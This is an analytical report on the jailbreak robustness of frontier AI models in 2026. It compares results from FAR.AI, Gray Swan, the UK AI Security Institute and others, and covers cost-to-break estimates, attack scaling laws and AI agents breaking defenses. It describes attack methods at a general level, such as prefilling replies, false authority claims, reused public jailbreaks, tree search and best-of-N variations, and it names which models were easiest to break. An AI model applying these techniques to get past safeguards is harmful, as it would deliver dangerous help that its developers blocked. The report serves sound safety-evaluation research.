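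Anthropic retrained the filter, which now blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. This shows that the company can fix a known attack within weeks, an advantage that published vision defenses never had. The result is weak evidence of how well the filter blocks variations on the attack, because Anthropic trained it on the same technique it then tested. The new filter also flags more harmless coding requests.

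The wide margin had already inconvenienced users. SecurityWeek reported that up to 5% of early Fable 5 sessions triggered the weaker model. That figure isn't directly comparable with the weapons filter's 0.05% refusal rate, because a session may contain many requests. But a high rate makes sense for cybersecurity, where a defender checking code for flaws does much the same thing as an attacker.

In August, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filters, cutting blocks by about 85% while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Most of the earlier blocks had evidently stopped requests that the company was willing to allow.

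Fable 5.1, released in September, gives a cleaner measurement of how much the safeguards reduce performance, because it has the same weights as the less restricted Mythos 5.1. It scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Anthropic attributes this loss to the cybersecurity filters in its own table, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. According to the same post, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 got its answer from the weaker fallback model. If so, the filters kept attackers away from the strongest model even when they failed to stop the attack.

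### Who decides what counts as a serious break

A developer's claim that no one has found a serious jailbreak depends on its definition of "serious". Soon after Fable 5 came out, someone publicly claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest protections to obtain truly dangerous content. Both sides could have been right, because getting a model to drop a refusal is easier than getting past a separate filter.

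Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it.

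If the first score is zero, so is the overall rating. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before anyone had a tool that could find the flaw. Today it would rate zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

This is a sensible way to decide which reports to deal with first, but it makes ratings a poor measure of robustness over time, because the same break of the same filter gets a lower rating as freely available models improve. Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but there could still be many less severe ones. Anthropic says in the same document that the model's filters keep a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, and that they still trigger more often than those on another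 model, Opus 5. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's filters did at launch.

### The pause in November 2026

Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, on November 9, 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone, while approved organizations can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

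Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. He said this was because the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

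Some news reports, including Johnson's, confused the release pause with a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no particular incident prompted the training delay. The release pause, which is the decision relevant to jailbreaks, has a more specific cause and no fixed end date.

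The pause is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't consider the problem solved. A company has little reason to say its filters fall short if they don't, and holding back a finished model costs it sales. Anthropic may have given up less than it seems, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which came as the company faced growing criticism from people who work on AI safety.

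A more capable model can do more damage after a single successful jailbreak, so a filter that is good enough for one model may be inadequate for the next. Amodei's statement therefore doesn't mean that anyone had broken the filters on the models already in use, or that those filters had become weaker. In his explanation, he gave no test result and didn't say whether the filters were missing too many attacks or blocking too many legitimate requests. In September Anthropic had said it was still working on both problems.

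## How deployed models compare and how the cost to break has changed

During 2026, several outside groups ran the same attacks on models from different companies. Their results suggest that some developers are far ahead of others in jailbreak robustness. The groups' findings also conflict in places, sometimes about the same model.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran the most direct comparison in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. The techniques can form more than 100 million attacks, of which the team tried 1,500. The software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced jailbreaker chose the techniques for the other 500.

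They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 on each of five topics: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests ask for specific technical details without giving a reason, and the other half are openly malicious. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team narrowed the attacks down separately for each model and topic:

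1. Try the attack on 8 requests. Keep it if it works on at least 4.
2. Try it on 24 other requests. Keep it if it works on at least 12.
3. Run it on all 72. If it works on 75% of them, count it as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | 58 dollars |
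| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 278 dollars |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal on at least one topic. The expert mostly did better where random attacks already worked. On the two weaker models, the topics with the highest success rates were nearly the same for both sets of attacks.

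Like their successors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 no longer had this weakness, but on every other topic it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. xAI had evidently improved its biology safeguard and left the others mostly unchanged.

### What 58 dollars pays for

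FAR.AI spent about 3,650 dollars on random attacks against Grok 4.5 and found 63 universal jailbreaks, which gives the figure of 58 dollars per jailbreak. This average doesn't quite measure the cost of finding just one, because many of the 63 may be small variations on the same idea, and an attacker also has to check that a promising attack works reliably.

Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate. They imagine an attacker who tries each attack on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in total. (That is how many requests it takes to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with reasonable confidence.) The expected cost is

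$$\text{cost} = c\,\bigl[8 + s\,(103-8)\bigr]\cdot\frac{V}{W}\cdot r$$

where $c$ is the price of one attempt, $s$ is the share of attacks that survive the first check, $V$ is the number of attacks in the pool, and $W$ is the expected number that pass both checks. The last factor, $r$, is 1 if the successful attacks are all different, and it grows as they become more alike.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of attacks survive the first check, and 40 of 1,000 would pass both. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 attempts per attack, which costs 1.75 dollars, and goes through about 25 attacks. If $r$ is 1.5, the total comes to about 66 dollars. With the real data, the estimates are:

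| Topic | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 102 dollars | 307 dollars | Over 14,200 dollars |
| Biological | Over 14,200 dollars | Over 14,200 dollars | Over 14,200 dollars |
| Radiological and nuclear | 136 dollars | 393 dollars | Over 14,200 dollars |
| Explosives | 164 dollars | 316 dollars | Over 14,200 dollars |
| Cyberattacks | 206 dollars | 581 dollars | Over 14,200 dollars |

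The two methods can give very different prices. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a cyberattack jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24 using the simple division, while the formula gives $206. Both methods rank the models in the same order, and that order never changed when Timm and colleagues varied the formula's assumptions.

The $14,200 figure comes from a statistical rule, not a successful attack. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need at least 333 attempts on average, though a lucky attacker might succeed on the tenth.

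None of these prices includes the time it took to build the toolkit, and Timm and colleagues say the prices are only a relative guide for attackers who don't have it. They also didn't check whether the models' answers were correct.

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may be weaker in biology than the table suggests. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic grader with human labels and found that it missed 24% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of successes on every attack, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses probably weren't spread that evenly, since Grok 4.3 still had ten universal jailbreaks in biology.

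Missed jailbreaks are less of a worry for the strongest models. In an earlier trial run, people read 100 replies from GPT-5.5 and 100 from Claude Opus 4.7. After a second review they found no jailbreaks in either set, so the grader could not have missed any.

### Attacks that adapt to the model

FAR.AI's test left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's replies. In The Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI acknowledged that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Adaptive attacks need a new search against each model, which would have cost too much for 1,500 attacks. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show only that these models resist combinations of known techniques.

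*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* uses an uncensored open-weight model to write the attacks and counts an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judge models classified the reply as harmful. A later version adds Fable 5.1.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which follows up the most promising attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
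| Repeated rewriting after each refusal | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial run) | Not run |
| One persuasive rewrite, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Tree search worked against Fable 5 more than a hundred times as often as fixed disguises did. Successful searches usually needed only one or two rounds of rewriting.

This is consistent with FAR.AI's result. The search got harmful answers to 393 of 7,826 requests (5%), usually with a different prompt for each, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in a domain with the same method. The requests also cover far more than weapons and hacking, including misinformation, fraud and bad medical advice. Anthropic's strongest filters cover only a few topics, and the models are mostly vulnerable on other topics. Persuasion got Fable 5.1 to give harmful answers to 45.6% of requests about psychological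 manipulation, while both Fable models had rates near zero on writing software exploits.

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models and did worst. The two kinds of attack that all three faced had an overall success rate of 2.7% against Fable 5, 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. Part of the difference may come from the attacker, because the Fable 5.1 tests came months later and used a newer attacking model. But a newer attacker can't easily explain why persuasion improved so much more than tree search, so Fable 5.1 is probably more vulnerable to persuasion.

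Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against tree search came mostly from declining to reply more often. Fable 5 replied to only 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that the models answered, tree search succeeded about equally often, 9.7% of the time for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

### How many attempts a break takes

People still find attacks that automated systems miss. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public contests in which participants try to get forbidden behavior from models without knowing which model they are attacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 24 models from a contest held November 16 to 27, 2026. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

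One can turn these rates into a number of attempts. If every attempt has the same probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one break after

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. That is about 231 attempts for GPT-6.1 Terra and 6 for Nemotron. Gray Swan also tests models with jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Here are three of the newest models, with the same conversion:

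| Model | Chemical: breaks per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Biological: breaks per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 50 | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 30 | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 12 | 6.2% | 11 |

Google's model is still weaker than OpenAI's, as it was in FAR.AI's test four months earlier, though the gap looks much smaller here. But these figures count single breaks, and even a well-defended model will have some.

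Real attempts aren't independent, so we can't use these numbers to predict how many attempts a particular person would need. Suppose 99 of 100 attackers don't know how to break a model, and the other succeeds in 30% of attempts. The average success rate is 0.3% per attempt, the same as for GPT-6.1 Terra. But the skilled attacker needs only about 2 attempts for an even chance of success, while the other 99 could each try 231 times, or even 10,000 times, without success.

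Alongside the November results, Gray Swan's tracker lists 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, an average success rate of 2.8% per attempt. Only 1,179 participants had any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Many participants presumably gave up well before that, but much of the difference between participants must come from differences in skill and from people reusing methods that had worked.

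There are other reasons to distrust the conversion. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so a ten-message conversation that ends in a break has a success rate of 10%, even if the first nine messages were necessary. Attackers also learn from refusals, which raises their chances over time, but on a commercial service the company may notice them and close their accounts.

### Models that anyone can download

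An attacker who can't break the best-defended model can try a different one. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, reported on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights. It refused every harmful request when they asked directly. They then tried three simple attacks on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism:

| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
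|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak for the previous model | 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim of authority | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Writing the opening of the model's reply | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The public jailbreak worked without changes, although it had circulated on social media for use on an older DeepSeek model. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Timm and colleagues later used a jailbroken copy of the same model to draft the harmful requests for their own test.

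Struppek and colleagues ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own paid service, where the company could have added filters or blocked the public jailbreak. It can't do either for people who have downloaded the weights, so they can keep using a weakness indefinitely. According to the UK AI Security Institute, they can also switch off any separate filters and use basic techniques to remove a model's trained refusals at little cost. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

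How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about 8 months behind the frontier. So even if the best closed models had perfect safeguards, a determined person could still get roughly the capabilities those models had 8 months earlier. This kind of delay, which shrinks as open models catch up, gives others time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The UK AI Security Institute calls it an "adaptation buffer".

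### Why the tests disagree

A second test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to contradict the first. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, sent 264 harmful requests to each of eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten using published types of jailbreak (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). The jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7%, but the share fell for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two other models.

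Struppek and colleagues reported three attacks that worked, while Maple and colleagues averaged the results of eleven, so the two tests measured different things. For misuse, the best attack matters more than the average one. If one of eleven attacks always works and the other ten never do, the average success rate is 9%, but an attacker who knows which one works succeeds every time.

A model can also refuse a request because it looks like a jailbreak, even if it would have answered the plain version. Maple and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the falling rates, and that some models may have failed to understand the rewritten requests. Their choice of topics also makes such falls more likely. Models often gave unsafe replies to plain requests for sexual content (20.3%), so that rate had room to fall, and it dropped to 17.7% under attack. The rate rose from 3.7% to 17.9% for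 weapons capable of mass harm, and from 1.6% to 16.7% for violent crime.

Graders cause further disagreement. On a set of human-labeled replies, the MLCommons grader missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those rates can't hold on the benchmark itself, where the measured unsafe share was 18.7%. Wrongly flagging 37.9% of safe replies would have put that share at 37.9% or higher. The labeled replies were presumably harder to judge, so the grader's accuracy on the benchmark is unknown.

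The five judges in the study of Anthropic's models also disagreed. They regraded 6,840 replies that an earlier grader had flagged. Four of them rated between 58% and 67% of the replies harmful, but the fifth, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% harmful, so using Gemini alone would have produced a far lower success rate.

Even the instructions a company gives its model before a conversation starts can change how often attacks succeed. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the attacks fixed and added ordinary instructions about the model's personality. On one older model, Llama-2-7B, this raised an attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. On another model, it cut a different attack's success rate from 54% to 2%. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities made the attack work better.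 These were small models without separate filters, so commercial systems may vary less. But most tests leave out such instructions, even though most products have them.

| Test | Attacks | Topics | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | Fixed combinations of known techniques | Weapons and cyberattacks | One attack works on 75% of a topic's requests |
| *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface*, 2026 | Mostly automated, some adaptive | Ten broad categories of harm | Four of five judges call one reply harmful |
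| Gray Swan, November 2026 | People in a contest | Forbidden behaviors set by the contest | A single break |
| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | Three chosen attacks | Weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism | A harmful answer to one request |
| Maple and colleagues, 2026 | Eleven fixed attacks, averaged | Eleven kinds of harm | One reply breaks the safety standard |

The rows differ in so many ways that percentages from different rows can hardly be compared. Comparisons between models within a row are more reliable because every model faces the same attacks and grader, but they can still mislead if the grader is less accurate on one model's replies than on another's.

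### One jailbreak, two verdicts

People also disagree about which successful jailbreaks should count. The clearest example is the US government's decision in June 2026 to restrict Fable 5 because of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak.

Anthropic complied but objected. According to a summary by the security company F5 (2026), it argued that every model in use has narrow jailbreaks like this one, and that finding one shouldn't be a reason to recall a product that serves hundreds of millions of people. If the government had applied the same standard to every company, it would have had to recall all the models in FAR.AI's test and most of those in Gray Swan's contest.

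FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after it came back and ranked it level with GPT-5.6 Sol as the most secure model. About a month earlier, the government had judged the same model too easy to jailbreak. The main reason for the difference is probably that the Amazon jailbreak worked on a few tasks, while FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on most tasks. Anthropic had retrained a filter in between, but even without the new filter, a jailbreak like Amazon's might well have left FAR.AI's result at zero.

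Treating every break as serious would fail every model and give developers no credit for making jailbreaks rarer or narrower. A 75% threshold excludes an attack that works on half of all requests, even though an expert could find such an attack very useful.

The severity scale that Anthropic has proposed with other companies instead rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. On that scale, the Amazon jailbreak would probably rate low, because Anthropic found that older and weaker models could find the same flaws. FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 are harder to rate, since nobody checked how much the answers would help an attacker. They could rate zero if DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives the same help to anyone who spends 15 minutes on it. That rating would fairly describe the added danger, but it wouldn't show whether Grok's safeguards work.

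### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The best evidence on how the effort needed to break deployed models has changed comes from tests that record how much time experts spent. The UK AI Security Institute has the most consistent record because its own team attacks the systems and always looks for a universal jailbreak. The table also includes results from Anthropic's bounty programs and FAR.AI's DeepSeek test.

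| Reported | System and topic | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | UK AI Security Institute's earlier system, biology | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | A system released six months later, biology | Over 7 hours |
| December 2025 | A system that Davies described, biology | About 5 hours |
| December 2025 | The same system, other harmful topics | About 10 minutes |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic's separate input and output filters, weapons | 27 hours on average, by participants' own count |
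| Early 2026 | Anthropic's probe and filter, weapons | None in about 1,736 hours |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, weapons and cyberattacks | 15 minutes, with a public jailbreak |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, public bounty | None in about 1,000 hours |

On the best-defended systems and topics, the time needed for a break seems to have risen from minutes to hours and then to days or more. Going from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months means doubling about every five weeks. Another year at that pace would take the time to around 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work, but the tests in the table are much too short to show whether anything like that has happened.

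They do support a smaller claim. Even on a cautious reading, the Fable 5 bounty took 330 hours per universal jailbreak, more than forty times the Institute's 7 hours. But bounty participants may be less skilled than the Institute's specialists, who also work with the companies whose systems they test. Anthropic's bounty program has missed a universal jailbreak that outside experts found. The real increase since 2025 could therefore be much less than fortyfold.

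The other results in the table hardly changed, and 10 or 15 minutes was still enough to jailbreak an open-weight model, or to jailbreak a model on a topic outside biology. The Institute also found that robustness varied by company, topic and kind of access. It notes that biology may be easier to defend than other areas because fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask about its most dangerous parts.

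More capable models aren't automatically harder to break. The Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public contest, and differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. It concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. FAR.AI's results fit that conclusion. Grok 4.5 did no better overall than Grok 4.3, and the two most resistant models came from companies that had worked on layered defenses for more than a year.

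Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Its inventors had to work out the method only once, and anyone who has the software pays mainly for queries and computing time. Companies can make the attack more expensive by limiting accounts or detecting the unusual traffic.

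## Whether scale favors the defender or the attacker

An automated attack mainly requires computing power, which developers can also use for defense. Several teams have tested which side gains more by varying one quantity at a time, such as model size or the number of attempts. The main experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, so the way success changed with scale may be a better guide to newer models than the exact percentages.

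### Model size and training against attacks

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). They turned most of the models into classifiers for tasks like spotting spam, because wrong labels are easier to count than harmful answers. Their main attack was GCG, a gradient method.

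Without defensive training, larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. On movie reviews, attack success fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On spam, the attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the task of picking the longer of two words, size made no difference.

Adversarial training with a stronger attack in each round helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds cut it to below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computing power.

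The protection carried over to some new attacks. The larger Pythia models stayed fairly robust when the attack string moved from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, but no model reliably withstood a string at the beginning. Vision networks are similarly vulnerable to changes outside the limit used in their training.

### When both sides spend ten times more

Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the defender does more adversarial training. On logarithmic scales the relationship is roughly a straight line, which corresponds to

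$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

Here $A$ is the compute the attacker needs for one input, $D$ is the compute spent on adversarial training, and $c$ is a constant for each model size. If the slope $s$ were 1, doubling the defender's compute would force the attacker to double theirs. Every model size studied had a slope below 1, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute.

Suppose the slope is 0.5, a value invented for illustration. If the defender uses ten times as much compute, the attacker needs only $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2, times as much to keep the same success rate. An attacker whose compute also grows tenfold then has about three times what they need. After three tenfold increases on both sides, they have about 32 times what they need.

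Increasing model size could reverse this, because larger models had a higher $c$. In the example, a larger model with four times the $c$ would more than cancel the attacker's gain from one tenfold increase. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing and the trend continues, but that is a long extrapolation from small classifiers.

The slope also doesn't account for how often each side must spend compute. In one spam test, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training compute succeeded half the time. Adversarial training with ten times the attack's compute cut its success rate to under 10%. The defender does this training once, while the attacker must spend compute on every input, so a defender who faces thousands of separate attacks can use much more compute than any one of them and still use less than all of them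 combined. A universal jailbreak removes much of this advantage because the attacker can reuse it.

The experiments didn't include separate filters, which provided most of the protection in Anthropic's 2025 bounty program. They also used GCG to generate the training attacks, though Howe and colleagues say that methods working on a model's internal numbers would take less compute. Both choices make the results look worse for defenders. But the slopes were even lower when the attacker used a method the model hadn't trained on.

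In vision, ten times more compute adds only about 2.5 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet may have more room for improvement. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a network with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples, that kept 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual limit. That is well above the 62.1% that Bunzel lists as the current best.

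### More time to reason

A developer can also use more compute while the model is answering. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how long two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, worked on a problem before replying. They did no adversarial training for these tasks.

Many of the tasks had one clearly correct response. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem despite inserted text meant to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. On tasks like these, more reasoning usually lowered the attack success rate, in many cases to nearly zero. Sometimes the rate rose at first, perhaps because the model needed some reasoning to do what the attacker wanted.

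The results were worse on requests for harmful help. Attackers often worded a request so that answering it didn't clearly break the rules, and extra reasoning didn't reliably stop them. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't fix a vague one. The experiment is therefore more encouraging for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. The researchers also tested an attack that tries to reduce the model's reasoning, so attackers may be able to undo some of the increase.

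*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning time helps most when a model is already robust, because the attack then resembles something in the model's training data. If that is right, longer reasoning would supplement adversarial training but couldn't replace it.

### A stronger attacker or a stronger target

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested language models against each other in more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 models as targets. The attackers, whose safety training had been removed, used four methods that imitate human jailbreakers and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

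They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. If the attacker scores $a$, the target scores $t$ and the success rate is $p$, their median fit across targets is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.73\left(\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right) - 0.79$$

This gives:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 73% | 50% | 72% |
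| 50% | 73% | 7.5% |
| 73% | 73% | 31% |

Equal improvements on both sides cancel out, because the formula depends only on the gap between their test scores. It doesn't use compute, so this result doesn't contradict Howe and colleagues. The second row is more worrying for developers, because a released model keeps the same score while attackers move on to better models. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

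They also forecast how often human attackers will succeed, assuming a human would score 89.8%. The formula predicts a success rate of 31% against a model with the same score, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 2% against one that scores 98%.

There are good reasons to doubt this forecast. A gain of a few points near the top of a test is a poor measure of how much better a model resists people, who also learn from experience and share methods. In November 2026, participants in Gray Swan's contest were still breaking some of the newest models.

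Developers' choices also matter. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their ability scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavier safety training. With those four excluded, the target's ability explained about 83% of the variation in how easily it could be jailbroken. The UK AI Security Institute found only about 10% in its own comparison. One likely reason for the gap is that Panfilov and colleagues included some very weak models, which makes ability look more important. For choosing between today's leading models, the Institute's result is probably the better guide.

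### More attempts

Attackers can also keep trying. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests with 100 variations and 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 variations cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

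Success followed a power law in the number of attempts $N$:

$$-\ln(\text{success rate}) = a\,N^{-b}$$

The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that $a$ is about 3.2 and $b$ about 0.28. The formula then gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000.

Suppose an attacker goes from 100 attempts to 1,000, and the developer spends ten times more on defense. By these numbers, the developer breaks even only if the extra spending would have cut the attacker's success rate at 100 attempts from 41% to about 18%. Hughes and colleagues found that $b$ was similar for many models while $a$ varied widely, so the models differed mainly in how high the success rate started, and less in how quickly it grew with more attempts.

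*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this pattern to differences between requests. Repeated attempts at a single request quickly reduce the chance that all of them fail, but some requests are far harder than others. Suppose attempts work 10% of the time on a third of requests, 0.1% on another third and 0.001% on the rest. The attacker then succeeds on 37% of requests after 100 attempts at each, 55% after 1,000 and 70% after 10,000, because each tenfold increase gets through on more of the harder requests.

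Forecasts for larger budgets therefore depend on the hardest requests, and a short test reveals little about those. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes work in which growth changes from a power law to a faster exponential at large $N$. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) instead fits a formula in which some requests never break, so success levels off below 100%. A test that stops at 100 attempts can't distinguish a request that never breaks from one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts.

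*Depth, Not Breadth* also gives results for a Llama model with different defenses:

| Defense | Attack | Success after 1 attempt | Success after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random variations | 11.3% | 89% |
| SAGE | Random variations | 0.0% | 3% |
| SAGE | A stronger attack | 4.7% | 67% |
| Text cleanup and a filter | A stronger attack | 2.9% | 6% |

Someone who tested SAGE only with random variations would have thought it nearly unbreakable. Switching to a better attack helped far more than making 99 more attempts with random variations.

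The last row is more favorable to defenders. If every request had a 2.9% chance of breaking on each independent attempt, 95% would have broken after 100 attempts. Only 6% did, so nearly all the successes must have come from the same few requests. Repeated attempts help an attacker little against such a defense, though the estimate is uncertain (the interval runs from 2% to 11%).

Extra attempts still help against current models, as the agent swarm tests of Gemini 4 Argon showed.

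### AI systems that do the attacker's research

Better attacks usually come from research, which AI systems can increasingly do. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether language models can break published image defenses without help. The AI agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the usual limit on how much each can change. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its accuracy on the originals.

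The benchmark has 51 real implementations, taken from 46 papers, and 24 simplified ones from a course on testing defenses.

| Attacker | Simplified defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The top scores date from July 2025 and seem to be the latest published. An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the real defenses:

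1. It got 31 of the 51 running in a usable form.
2. It obtained gradients for 22.
3. It made a one-step attack work on 13.
4. It broke 11 with a many-step attack.

Half of the 40 failures by the agent that scored 37% came before it had started on the gradients. None of the models tested could break any of the 16 defenses written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow. These early failures are mostly programming problems, and coding agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so a current agent would probably score much higher.

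The agent also never worked out how to get around a defense whose gradients existed but pointed the wrong way, and better programming might not fix this weakness. Human experts had to solve that problem to break many of the vision defenses.

The attempts were cheap, costing $0.51 to $3.74 per defense depending on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.51 per defense attempted, or about $4 for each real defense it broke. Some of these breaks may not count against the original defense, because the researchers sometimes used simplified versions or poor settings.

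In 2026, researchers also used AI agents to improve attacks on language models, and *Claudini* describes its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

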